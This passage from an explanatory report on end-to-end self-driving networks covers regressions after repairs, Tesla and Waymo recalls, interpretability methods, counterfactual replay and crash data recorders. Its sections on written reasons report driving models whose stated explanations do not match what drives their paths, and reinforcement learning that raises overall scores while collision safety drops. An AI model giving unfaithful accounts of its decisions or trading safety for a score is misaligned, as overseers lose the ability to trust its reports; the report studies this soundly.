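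Over five rounds, the planner's score rose from 60.67 to 83.52 out of 100. Without the stored corrections and related safeguards, it reached 79.51 in the fourth round and fell to 76.17 in the fifth.

The first round also made the planner drive too cautiously. Its collision score improved from 75.55 to 91.36, but its progress score fell from 94.81 to 74.68 and took several rounds to recover. Between the third and fifth rounds, the overall score rose by almost three points while the collision score fell from 94.85 to 93.20, a decline that the overall score alone would not show.

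Gong and colleagues corrected the planner on the same 272 scenes they used to score it. Their result therefore shows that repeated repairs can accumulate without undoing one another, but it does not show that the planner would avoid similar mistakes in new scenes.

### More data, and which data

Training on more human driving can achieve very little, even though it seems like the safest repair. When Gong and colleagues trained their planner on human recordings of the same difficult scenes, its score rose by only 0.12 points. The human drivers had not entered the situations where the planner failed, so their recordings did not show how to recover from them. Nvidia's team encountered the same problem with lane keeping in 2016.

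Training on higher-scoring examples can make the final network worse. In *Aligning Multi-Trajectory Supervision with Policy Optimization for VLA Driving*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used NAVSIM, a benchmark that gives a network one recorded moment and scores its planned path for the next four seconds. Adding high-scoring example paths raised the network's score after imitation learning from 86.4 to 87.2. But after both versions went through the same reinforcement learning, the network trained with the extra paths scored 85.8, while the one trained without them scored 90.3. Zhang and colleagues think the extra paths were too far from what the network would normally do. They got the best result, 91.1, by keeping only paths close to its existing behaviour.

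*RefineDrive* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea to repair failures. Its network plans a path from a front camera image, the car's motion and its recent path. When a planned path leads to a collision, the simulator records when it happens and which object the car hits. Software then searches a bank of human-driven paths for one that is safe in the same scene and close to the failed path. The network trains on both the diagnosis and the corrected path.

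On NAVSIM scenes kept out of training, this raised the score from 87.7 to 88.6. Using what the human driver did gave 88.2, and leaving out the diagnosis gave 88.3. The differences are small, but the approach makes sense, because a car whose only mistake at dusk was braking late doesn't also need to learn the human driver's slightly different position in the lane.

### What reinforcement learning can damage

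Sun and colleagues then added reinforcement learning. When they rewarded the overall NAVSIM score, it rose from 88.6 to 91.1, mostly because the car made more progress. But the collision score fell from 98.7 to 98.2, so its shortfall from 100 grew by more than a third. They avoided this with a reward that always ranks a safe path above an unsafe one, however much progress the unsafe path makes. The network then scored 91.7 overall, with the same progress and no drop in the collision score. They report only averages, so we don't know how many individual scenes got worse.

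Zhang and colleagues chose 658 scenes in which their starting network had collided or left the road in all five attempts, and used them to compare their new training method with ordinary reinforcement learning. Their method succeeded in 93 scenes where the ordinary method failed, and failed in 20 where the ordinary method succeeded.

| Original failure | Scenes | Repairs | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|
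| Left the road | 480 | 59 | 14 |
| Collided | 165 | 32 | 6 |
| Both | 13 | 2 | 0 |

This experiment doesn't measure how often a repair breaks something that used to work, because the starting network had failed in all 658 scenes. There was about one regression for every five repairs, but the regressions are relative to another retrained network. Some of the repairs are also only partial. In one, the car no longer collides but still comes too close to a collision.

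In *MindDrive*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that too much reinforcement learning can erase its gains. Their network completed 49.30% of simulated test routes after imitation alone and 55.09% after two rounds of reinforcement learning, but further training lowered this to 45.12%. They attribute the fall to catastrophic forgetting. Penalizing the network for moving too far from its original decisions helped a great deal, and without the penalty it completed 46.73% of routes.

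They also added penalties for different mistakes one at a time. When they penalised running red lights as well as collisions, the overall success rate rose slightly, from 50.70% to 51.47%, but success at overtaking fell from 71.11% to 57.77%. Adding penalties for leaving the route and ignoring stop signs raised success at overtaking to 75.56%.

### Changing fewer weights, or none

A repair made with adapters can still affect situations it wasn't meant for, because every scene passes through the added layers, even though adapters change only a small share of a network's weights. In ContinualDrive, plain adapters broke twice as many scenes for Diffusion Planner as changing all the weights did.

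Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, get around this with a correction that normally stays switched off:

new action = original action + g × correction

The original weights don't change. The gate g is 0 while the original network can keep the car safe, so the car behaves exactly as before. If the car is heading for a collision but can still recover, g becomes 1 and a second trained network adjusts the path until the danger has passed.

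They tested this on 1,708 simulated scenes, 244 of which the original network drove unsafely. They also used ordinary reinforcement learning to retrain all of the original network's weights on the same unsafe scenes.

| Method | Unsafe scenes repaired | Safe scenes broken | Unsafe scenes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated correction | 117 of 244 | 13 of 1,464 | 140 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 111 of 244 | 593 of 1,464 | 726 |

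The two methods repaired almost the same number of scenes, but ordinary reinforcement learning roughly tripled the network's total number of failures. A team that tested only the 244 known failures would have thought both repairs worked. The comparison is somewhat unfair to reinforcement learning, though, because it trained only on unsafe scenes, and replaying safe ones would probably have prevented some of the new failures.

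Guan and Li prove that their method keeps the car safe whenever the car can still recover, but the proof assumes that the gate has exact information about when recovery is possible. In practice, two more trained networks estimate this, so the gate can open needlessly or too late. It opened in about 6% of the scenes that were already safe. In one repaired scene, the car was slowing for a red light, and the correction made it speed up to get past a vehicle coming from the side. A scene counts as safe if the car neither collides nor leaves the road, so the repair's success doesn't show whether the car obeyed the light.

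An engineer could also edit the weights directly. In the two-weight example, they could calculate that adding 0.5 to w₂ and leaving w₁ alone corrects the response to the pedestrian without changing the response to the shadow. But this protects only the scenes included in the calculation. The car would brake twice as hard as before for a pale signpost, which is upright but not dark. ContinualDrive's gradient projection uses the same principle during training, and for PlanTF it fixed three scenes but still broke nine.

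A hand-written rule outside the network can cause new failures only when it takes effect, and engineers can read the exact conditions under which it does. But a rule for the dusk pedestrian would have the same detection problem as a runtime checker, and rules can interfere with one another as more are added.

For the dusk fault, the best-supported choice is probably to fine-tune the network on small corrections of its own mistakes while replaying a broad sample of older scenes. A gated correction would be a reasonable temporary fix if its gate can detect the danger. The simulations Guan and Li used supply the positions of other road users, so they don't test whether a gate could detect a dark coat in an image.

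### Tesla's poor-visibility warnings

In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating crashes of cars using FSD in glare, fog or other conditions that reduce camera visibility. When it closed the first stage of the investigation, NHTSA listed nine crashes, one of them fatal, and described the defect as a failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver appropriately.

The agency moved to a more detailed engineering analysis in March 2026. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reported that the analysis covered 3,203,754 cars and that Tesla may have under-reported related crashes. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* reported that the agency was looking at six more crashes that might be related. Tesla had introduced the warning system when it stopped using radar and relied on cameras alone.

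Tesla had already developed an update, but it might have prevented only three of the nine crashes, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*. In its opening notice for the engineering analysis, NHTSA (2026) confirmed it would evaluate Tesla's updates to the warning system, including whether drivers get enough time to respond. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA asks Tesla for details of the update's design, testing and schedule.

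The figure of three in nine is an estimate of what would have happened with different software, so the true number could be higher or lower. But if it is about right, Tesla's update fixed only some of the ways the warning fails. Briefly's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is on the cusp of a recall*, a news digest, adds that the agency did not know which cars had received the update. Without that information, investigators can't tell whether a later crash happened despite the repair or in a car that never had it.

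The obvious way to catch the other six cases is to make the system more sensitive, but it would then also warn more often when the cameras can see well enough. Drivers who get many needless warnings may start to ignore them. A test set containing only scenes with fog or glare wouldn't reveal this problem.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's system has readable intermediate outputs and a separate checker, so it is not purely end-to-end. These may give its engineers more help in finding faults than Tesla's or Wayve's engineers have. Even so, Waymo's cars kept illegally passing stopped school buses after the company issued a fix.

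NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped or began to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, then set off again too early. The report also mentions features Waymo designed to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles. This suggests that behaviour useful around some vehicles may have interfered with the proper response to a school bus.

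The fault may itself have been a regression. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covers software released on or after 20 August 2025 and before 5 November. If earlier software handled the buses correctly, the August update introduced the fault and Waymo's tests missed it.

All of Waymo's cars had the new software by 17 November, according to regulatory filings cited in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. But the school district in Austin, Texas, said that five violations had occurred after Waymo assured it that updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. In a letter quoted by Government Technology, the district called the updates "clearly not working as intended" and described a Waymo car driving past a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car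 was still in the road. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the district wanted Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times.

Some of those five violations may have involved cars still waiting for the update, but the incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026 happened about two months after the last car received it. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal crash investigator, puts the recall at 3,067 vehicles. It is examining the January incidents and has not yet determined their cause, which may differ from the one Waymo fixed. Either way, the update did not end the problem.

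When Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. That can be true even if the cars handle stopped school buses badly, because they encounter school buses in only a very small part of their driving.

### What a regression suite can miss

A suite has to be large to catch rare new failures. If an update breaks one scene in 1,000, a suite of 500 randomly chosen scenes has about a 61% chance of missing it. By the same formula as for failure-free miles, the team needs about 3,000 scenes to be 95% sure of catching it.

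The type of test matters too. Li and colleagues found that six of the 12 updated versions of PlanTF would have passed an open-loop test, although all six scored lower than the original when they drove.

The overall pass rate can stay fairly steady while many individual results change. In the same study, a typical update to PlanTF changed the result, from pass to fail or the reverse, in more than a quarter of the scenes outside the group it trained on. The overall pass rate changed by no more than six percentage points, because many of the gains and losses cancelled out. Some of the changes were due to chance, since two planners trained the same way with different random seeds disagreed on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenes. If a repaired network passes the dusk test once, the team should therefore check whether it still passes when trained with another seed.

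A new version of the policy can also pass the same test with a smaller safety margin. Suppose the old version stopped six metres short of a pedestrian at noon and the new one stops half a metre short. Both pass if the test checks only for collisions, but on a wet road the new version might not stop in time. The team would notice the change if it also recorded the distance to the pedestrian.

Updates may also damage a kind of driving they were not meant to change. Li and colleagues kept one group, labelled "high-speed", out of all the updates and used it only for testing. Even with replay, the average error of Diffusion Planner's planned paths in this group rose from 4.7 to 7.9 metres, though a change in how the researchers handled the weights at the start may explain part of the rise. Replay protects the abilities that the stored examples cover, and those examples did not include high-speed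 driving.

Companies build much of a regression suite from past failures, so it is best at catching mistakes their cars have already made. A network that starts braking for shadows after the dusk repair will still pass every old test if none of them contains a shadow.

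## Whether an explanation drawn from the network is the true cause

Before engineers can choose scenes for a repair, they need to know why the network braked late. They can draw explanations from it in forms such as pictures, lists of detected objects and written reasons. An explanation is faithful if it names what actually caused the output, and plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is true. Explanations that are only plausible are a particular danger with driving networks, because a network can learn to predict a driver's actions from something that doesn't influence the driver.

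### Braking because the brake light is on

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a hypothetical network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake in response to the light and ignores pedestrians.

This mistake could be hard to detect in recorded driving. For example, at ten frames a second, a driver who brakes for two seconds once a minute is braking in 20 of every 600 frames. If the brake light comes on one frame after the driver presses the pedal and goes off one frame after the driver releases it, a network that copies the light is wrong in only two of those 600 frames, so it agrees with the driver about 99.7% of the time. But when the network drives, nobody else presses the pedal, so the light never comes on and the car never brakes.

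De Haan and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that has to climb a hill, a simulated hopping robot and three Atari games, rather than with a real dashboard. They gave some policies the previous action as an extra input, which appeared in the games as a small number in the corner of the screen. All the policies matched held-out demonstrations almost perfectly, but those with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never did. In Pong, the extra input made the policy predict the expert's moves better but play worse.

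In a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, a network that received the car's recent path predicted recorded driving better than one that did not. But when the networks drove, the one that received the path covered about half the distance the other did and had 6.49 collisions on average, compared with 3.38, though the counts varied a lot.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls this problem a "standing hazard" of learning by imitation and lists two well-known forms, each of which has so far needed its own fix. A network that receives the car's speed may learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and one that receives past observations may learn to repeat its last action.

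Tesla's network receives the car's speed, so something similar could explain the late braking at dusk. In recorded driving, a car that has held 50 km/h for several seconds nearly always holds it for the next tenth of a second. A network that relied heavily on this pattern would brake only on very clear evidence of a pedestrian.

To correct the mistake, De Haan and colleagues trained one policy that could work with any of its inputs hidden, let it act with different inputs hidden, and kept the combination that did best. Thirty inputs allow about a billion combinations, too many to try, so they estimated each input's contribution from a small number of trials. On the hill-climbing and hopping tasks, a few dozen trials recovered most of the lost performance. They have not shown that this works for real driving. But changing an input and watching the result could reveal a mistake that recordings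 of the expert could not. Engineers can test every kind of explanation they use in the same way.

### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output. In the simplest version, software calculates for each pixel how much the steering or braking would change if that pixel became slightly brighter.

In 2017, Nvidia's team published another way to map what its steering network responds to. It combined the activity in all the image-processing layers and marked the regions where that activity stood out, such as lane markings, road edges and other cars. The team then tested the maps by shifting parts of the image sideways. Shifting only the marked regions changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting everything else had much less effect. This is good evidence that the marked regions influenced the steering, though steering was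 the network's only output.

Many heat maps have not had a test like this. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing the trained weights with random ones and making the map again. A random network has learned nothing about pedestrians, so a map that reflects learning should change completely. Some popular methods produced nearly the same map, because they mostly traced the edges of objects in the image. Other methods passed, including the simple one based on changes to each pixel. A method that failed could outline the pedestrian at dusk even if the network had never learned to brake for people.

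An explanation method can pass its tests and still mislead. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, point out that a network may respond to lighting, weather or the general layout of a scene, which are difficult to show as a patch of colour. In one planner they studied, the design of the image-processing layers also produced strong colours in the centre of the map, where a pedestrian straight ahead would appear, and these colours could hide the real signal.

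A heat map also can't answer the engineer's main question about the dusk collision. If the pedestrian stays uncoloured for the first 1.8 seconds, the network may have failed to detect the pedestrian, or it may have detected the pedestrian but not used that information in deciding whether to brake.

### Why a correct side output can mislead

If the pedestrian appeared in one of Tesla's side outputs in good time, it would be natural to conclude that the network saw the person and then made a bad decision. The following equations show why that may be wrong:

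h = F(o)

s = S(h)

a = A(h)

The first part of the network, F, turns the observations o into a long list of internal numbers, h. One branch, S, uses h to produce the side output s, and another, A, uses h to produce the driving action a. S and A have separate weights, so they can rely on different numbers in h.

One number in h might rise as soon as any upright figure appears, while another rises only when something large fills the lane ahead. If S relies on the first number and A on the second, the pedestrian appears on the display at 35 metres but the car brakes at 10. The display is correct, but it is based on a number that the branch controlling the brakes did not use. The car could also brake in time for someone who never appears on the display.

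Engineers can test for this by setting the first number to its value on an empty street and rerunning A. If the braking stays the same, A was not using that number in this scene. Motzkus and Bernhard ran similar tests on a planner that scores many possible paths and picks the best. They replaced one internal feature at a time with its average value and measured how the scores changed.

In one scene, ranking the features by how active they were gave a very different order from ranking them by how much they mattered to the chosen path. One of the most active features responded to road markings at left turns, but the car was going straight and the feature counted against that path. In a second planner, removing the rear camera's images did not change the features at all, even though the list of inputs would lead a reader to assume that the car was using that camera.

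Tesla does not appear to have published tests of whether its side outputs share a cause with the braking. Until it does, outsiders can't tell how much to trust those outputs as explanations.

### Features inside the network

Engineers can also look for meaning in the internal numbers. One method, called probing, is to train a small program to work out from h whether a pedestrian is present. If the program succeeds, h contains that information, but the braking may not depend on it, so a probe has the same weakness as a side output.

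Probing finds only what engineers think to look for. A sparse autoencoder can find features nobody has named in advance. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the internal numbers x as a combination of patterns:

x ≈ Dz

Each column of D is a pattern, and z lists how strongly each pattern is present. Training forces most entries of z to be zero, so a few patterns must account for each moment. This helps because a single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, while one of these patterns may respond to only one. Researchers then look at the scenes where a pattern is strongest and name it, for example "car ahead".

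In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a planner that uses a front camera, the intended route and the car's recent motion. They found groups of features for left turns, right turns, slow driving and fast driving. To measure how much each input affected the features, they combined 9,000 images with different routes and recent motions. The route and motion alone accounted for 67% of the variation in the features. The image alone accounted for 14%, and its combination with the other inputs accounted for about another 18%. These shares depend on the routes and motions chosen, but they suggest that a network with a camera may rely mostly on its other inputs.

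They then edited images to turn green lights red or to add stop signs and pedestrians. In the examples they show, a red light made the planner stop and a stop sign shortened its path. They also directly turned up each of the features that responded most to an edit and measured the effect on braking. If a feature that responds to pedestrians is what makes the car brake for them, the two measurements should agree. The measurements agreed on direction in 61% of cases, where guessing would give about 50%, and their correlation was 0.172, explaining about 3% of the variation. A feature that becomes active when a pedestrian appears is therefore weak evidence of why the car brakes.

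Motzkus and Bernhard found a clearer link in their planner, where features for a car ahead affected the score for obeying traffic lights. They think the planner had learned that a car close in front often means a junction or a red light. A planner that relies on this association might do well in traffic but worse when it is first in line at a light.

They also switched off three features that seemed to do harm. The planner's overall score rose from 0.50 to 0.59, compared with 0.52 for the original planner without the autoencoder. Its collision score improved from 0.918 to 0.972, but its progress score fell from 0.64 to 0.54, so part of the gain came from driving more cautiously. They chose the features for their effect on the scores, not for what the features represented, so an engineer can evidently make a useful repair this way without identifying what was wrong.

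The latest work, *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features* (November 2026), studies larger networks that combine driving with video prediction. Tao, Liu and colleagues searched three of these networks for features that match cars, large vehicles, roads and traffic lights, but not pedestrians. The best method's features averaged about 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both misses and false alarms.

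Tao and colleagues also changed features in two simulated scenes where one of the networks had planned a path into a truck. Strengthening a "car" feature prevented one collision, and removing a "road" feature prevented the other. But they had searched for changes that worked, and the first change was about ten times as large as all the original activity in that layer. A disturbance of that size might slow the car whatever the feature normally does. They leave the question of how specific the effects are to future work.

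### Written reasons and the camera image

Written reasons are the easiest explanations to read. The first version of Wayve's Lingo, released in 2023, commented on driving but did not drive, so it could describe a street very well without having any access to what made the car brake. Nvidia's Alpamayo models both explain and drive. They first write a single sentence that Nvidia calls a chain of causation, for example that the car should stop to yield to a pedestrian in the crosswalk. A second part of the model then generates the path from both the images and the sentence.

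A written reason can be faithful only if it depends on what the cameras see. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested this with DriveBench, a set of about 20,000 questions on driving scenes. They put the questions to 12 vision-language models, then replaced the images with black ones. On open-ended questions about what would happen next and what the car should do, OpenAI's GPT-4o kept about 95% of its score. On multiple-choice questions about how other road users were moving, it got 59.0% right with the original images and 59.5% with the black ones. People got 93.3% right with the original images.

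GPT-4o could apparently guess answers from clues in the question, such as which camera showed an object and where in the image it appeared. Other models depended on the images, and the accuracy of one version of Qwen2-VL fell from 60.0% to 23.5% without them. The scoring may also have been too generous, because another language model graded the open-ended answers and could reward sensible general advice. All 12 models are now old, and the test covered answering questions, not driving.

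Newer driving models have done better. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) took scenes where a model's stated reason for its driving named a particular object, and erased that object from the video. They ran 157 of these tests on Alpamayo-1.5, 164 on the earlier Alpamayo-R1 and 104 on AutoVLA, an academic model. The new reasons never treated the erased object as still there, but the planned path did not always match the new reason. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's stated reason changed from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left to avoid another vehicle, but its path stayed almost the same.

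### Written reasons and the planned path

Manalu and colleagues also left the video unchanged but replaced the model's decision in the text with a different one, such as "nudge right" instead of "nudge left", and let the model plan a path from the altered text. Any change in wording can shift the path a little, so they subtracted the shift caused by a harmless paraphrase. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

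| | Alpamayo-1.5 | Alpamayo-R1 | AutoVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift after changing the decision in the text | 0.64 m | 0.48 m | 0.26 m |
| Average shift after deleting the text | 0.01 m | 0.22 m | 0.67 m |
| Average shift after blanking the cameras | 3.28 m | 3.24 m | 2.58 m |
| Path went to the side the text stated | 71 of 155 | 59 of 121 | 66 of 74 |

AutoVLA's text predicted the car's path well, but changing the decision moved the path less than deleting the text did. The text and path probably agree because both come from the same reading of the scene. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes designs in which the path does not depend on the text, and these have the same weakness as a side output.

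Changing the decision had more effect with Alpamayo-1.5, though only about a fifth as much as blanking the cameras. Yet the direction stated in the model's unaltered text matched its path less than half the time.

That last result may look worse than it is. Manalu and colleagues judged direction by where the path ended, and a car that moves left around a parked truck and then returns to its lane could end up slightly to the right, especially on a bend. Ignoring altered text can also be the right behavior. If the text were an instruction to turn left into a wall, we would want the car to rely on its cameras instead. A weak link between text and path may therefore make a car safer, but it also makes the text a poorer explanation.

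Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, reported an even weaker link between the text and the path. They gave Alpamayo-1.5 reasons that contradicted one another, and its path did not change. But they tested only one scene, while Manalu and colleagues averaged over hundreds, so the text probably does have some influence on the path.

In their main test, Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models to work out which things in a scene affected the car. At a green light, for example, the light is the reason the car keeps going, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb would matter only after stepping out, and a parked car at the side doesn't matter. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9%, although some of its answers may have been marked wrong because of their format. A general-purpose model with the same language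 component scored 33.7 points higher. The researchers think that training can damage this ability when it rewards reasoning for producing the right path.

Across the 13 models, accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with how closely the planned paths matched recorded driving, so a close match is little reason to believe a model's explanations.

The same method could test Elluswamy's example, in which a car writes that the road is blocked and takes another route. Tesla could change the text to say the road is open. If the car still turned away, the text would not be controlling the steering.

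### Training a model to give consistent reasons

Developers could try to train models to give better reasons. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) first checked whether the reasons improve on their own, comparing 200 pairs of responses from Alpamayo models with and without reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning often improved the path even when the written reason stayed the same or got worse.

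A critic called Pinocchio checks whether a model's description fits the scene, whether its justification follows from the description, and whether its decision and path follow from the justification. Rewarding a model for passing these checks made it 4% more consistent than rewarding only agreement between text and action, and 18% more consistent than training on path error alone. It also responded to changes 1.6 times as well as an existing model in artificial scenes with rare events.

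Foutter and colleagues, one of whom works at Nvidia, prove that a faithful model would pass all their checks, but they acknowledge that a model can also pass while computing its path in some other way. Training a model on the checks could therefore make a false reason harder to catch. Their result on rare events is more convincing than the consistency scores because it depends on what the model does when the scene changes.

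### Replaying the dusk collision

Counterfactual replay applies that kind of test to a single event. Engineers change one thing in the recording, rerun the same version of the network and compare its output with the original run. The network doesn't need to produce an explanation.

In the dusk case, the engineers would edit the video and note when the car first brakes. Until that moment the car moves as it did in the recording, so they don't have to simulate its response. Some models, including Alpamayo, use random numbers to generate a path, so the engineers would need to reuse the original random numbers or run the model many times.

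The results might look like this:

| Change to the recording | Time from first step to first braking |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 s |
| Another coat, equally dark | 1.8 s |
| A light coat | 0.6 s |
| The whole scene as bright as noon | 0.5 s |
| Pedestrian steps out 50 m ahead instead of 35 m | 2.9 s |
| No pedestrian | No braking |

The car doesn't brake without the pedestrian, so the pedestrian caused the braking. Either a light coat or a brighter street would have made the car brake well within the 1.5-second deadline, which suggests that it braked late because the coat contrasted poorly with the background. The second dark coat is a control, because if it had changed the braking time, the engineers would suspect that the network was reacting to the editing.

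When the pedestrian is moved, the car starts to brake after 2.9 seconds. At 50 km/h it travels 40 metres in that time, so it is again 10 metres from the pedestrian when it starts to brake. If the network simply took 1.8 seconds to react, the car would have braked much sooner. The braking seems to depend on how close the person is or how large they look in the image. The engineers could find out which by repeating the test with a child at the same distance.

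All of this would help with a repair, but it doesn't explain why poor contrast delays the braking. The network may barely register a dark figure until it is close. Or the drivers in the training recordings may have braked late for pedestrians in dark coats, and the network copied them. Either cause would produce the same table. If the cause is the recordings, adding more of the same dusk footage could reinforce the late braking.

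The table also describes only one scene. To show that dark coats are a general problem, the team would need to make the same edits in many other recordings. It would also need to change some factors at the same time. Suppose the dark coat and the network's overreliance on the car's steady speed are each enough to make the network brake late. Changing only the coat would then make no difference, and the engineers might wrongly rule it out as a cause.

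Gagvani and colleagues warn that imperfect edits can also confuse the results. Manalu and colleagues chose their editing software by asking five people to rate its output, and the ratings averaged 4.61 out of 5. They also threw out scenes with obvious traces of editing, such as the red glow of an erased car's tail lights. But a network may react to traces that people don't notice. Brightening a scene is especially risky because the software has to generate detail the camera never recorded. The generated pedestrian could be easier to see than a real one at noon. Repeating the most important comparisons on a test track, with real coats and real dusk, would avoid errors from editing.

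### The comparison with human drivers

Defenders of end-to-end driving can reply that people don't explain themselves reliably either. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often can't observe the causes of their own behaviour and instead report causes that seem reasonable. A driver who looked at the radio for two seconds may say, and sincerely believe, that the pedestrian came out of nowhere. We still let people drive, and Kendall has a point that it is naive to expect a complete account from any complex intelligence.

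This is a good argument against requiring a full explanation before a network may drive, but it doesn't make the network's written explanations more believable. If anything, it is another reason to doubt explanations that a model learned from human ones.

A stronger reply is that engineers can test a network in ways that nobody can test a person. They can show the same version the same 1.8 seconds a thousand times, with a different coat, street light or speed each time, and earlier runs will not affect later ones. A human driver would know on the second run that someone was about to step out, so nobody could produce the replay table for a human driver. This is a real advantage in finding the cause of a particular late braking.

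People have an advantage too, because their mistakes are familiar. Investigators already know that dark coats are hard to see at dusk and that tired drivers react slowly, so they know what to ask. In DriveBench, when Xie and colleagues degraded the images, people's accuracy dropped, as we would expect, but most of the models' accuracy barely changed. A network might brake because branches are shaking, or judge a traffic light by the car in front, and a thousand replays with the pedestrian in different coats would not reveal either habit.

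Replay also requires the exact weights and the original video. Tesla does not give outsiders its weights, so for now the company whose car hit the pedestrian would decide which questions to ask.

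## What crash investigators can recover

After the collision at dusk, investigators would want to know who was driving, what the car did and why the network braked so late. A pedal log can show that the driver never touched the brake, and a speed log can show when the car began to slow. To find out why the network braked late, investigators also need its inputs and outputs, which the car may not have saved.

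The driver and the software can both be controlling a car when it crashes. In a Level 2 car, the driver can press the accelerator while the assistance system is on. The driver then sets the speed, but the software may still be steering.

### Which records exist, and how they disappear

An event data recorder stores signals such as speed and pedal position from around the time of a crash. It is often part of the module that fires the airbags. Most of the other useful records come from the driving system, and the maker controls them.

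| Record | What it helps to show | Who has it | How investigators can lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | Speed, braking and accelerator in the last seconds | The car's owner | The impact is too slight to save the data, or fire destroys the device |
| Assistance-system log | Whether the system was on and whether the driver overrode it | The maker, and the car for a time | Newer data replace it, or the car loses power before uploading it |
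| Video | The road, and sometimes the driver | The car, and the maker if the car uploaded it | Nobody saves the clip, or compression removes faint detail |
| Network outputs | The planned path or commands, and any side outputs | The maker, if the car saved them | The car never stores them |
| Software version and weights | Which network ran, and how it responds to the same input | The maker, and the car until its next update | An update replaces them in the car |

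A fire can destroy several sources of crash data at once. In April 2021, a Tesla Model S left a road near Spring, Texas, hit a tree and burned, and both people in it died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2021) reported that the fire destroyed the onboard storage device and damaged the module that can record speed, seat belt use and airbag deployment.

While its laboratory examined the module, NTSB looked outside the burned car for evidence about who was driving. Home security footage showed the owner getting into the driver's seat. Investigators also took a similar Tesla to the same road and found that its adaptive cruise control would switch on but its automatic steering would not.

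### What an American recorder has to save

US rules for event data recorders apply only to vehicles that have one, though nearly all new vehicles do. The European Union has required them in all new cars since 2024. The recorder continuously overwrites its data and saves the data only if an airbag fires or the crash is severe enough, which the US rule defines as a change in speed of at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds.

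The dusk collision might not reach that threshold. When a 1,800 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 26 km/h, the impact slows the car by about 1 km/h, and hard braking slows it by less than 4 km/h more in 150 milliseconds. Unless the manufacturer chooses to save smaller events, the recorder may keep no data from a fatal crash.

Since 2006 the rule has required five seconds of data before the crash, with two readings a second. At 50 km/h a car travels about 7 metres between readings, so investigators can't tell exactly where it began to brake. In December 2024 NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, raised this to 20 seconds and ten readings a second, which reduces the gap to 1.4 metres. The longer period would also show much more of a car's approach to an intersection.

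Few cars will have to meet the new requirement soon. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), published in May, delayed the start from September 2027 to September 2028 and phased in compliance. A quarter of each large manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles must comply in the first year, and all of them from September 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032.

Carmakers and suppliers had argued that recording 20 seconds of data requires more memory and larger capacitors, which supply the power to save the data if the crash cuts off the battery. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, replied that the change requires only minor software work and a little extra memory. NHTSA had estimated the cost at $0.87 to $2.20 a vehicle. The agency accepted the delay partly because a maker that couldn't comply in time might switch its recorders off, which the rule allows.

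The extension will help show what the car did, but not necessarily whether the driver or the software did it. For example, a reading of "brake on" could come from either. The engineering association IEEE asked NHTSA to adopt its standard for a separate automated-driving data storage system that records when a person or the software is in control. NHTSA declined because the request went beyond the rule it was amending. The standard also covers only Levels 3 to 5, so it wouldn't have applied to a supervised Tesla.

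Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in a recorder belong to the car's owner or lessee, and other people may read them only in certain circumstances. The Act doesn't give the owner the logs and video on the carmaker's servers, which are more likely to show what the driving network was doing.

### Tempe: the pedestrian in Uber's log

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was wearing a dark coat. The car had a modular driving system, and an Uber operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. Uber gave investigators data from the whole trip and, when they asked, a playback of what the sensors had recorded. From this, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructed the last seconds:

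| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and nowhere by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
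| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

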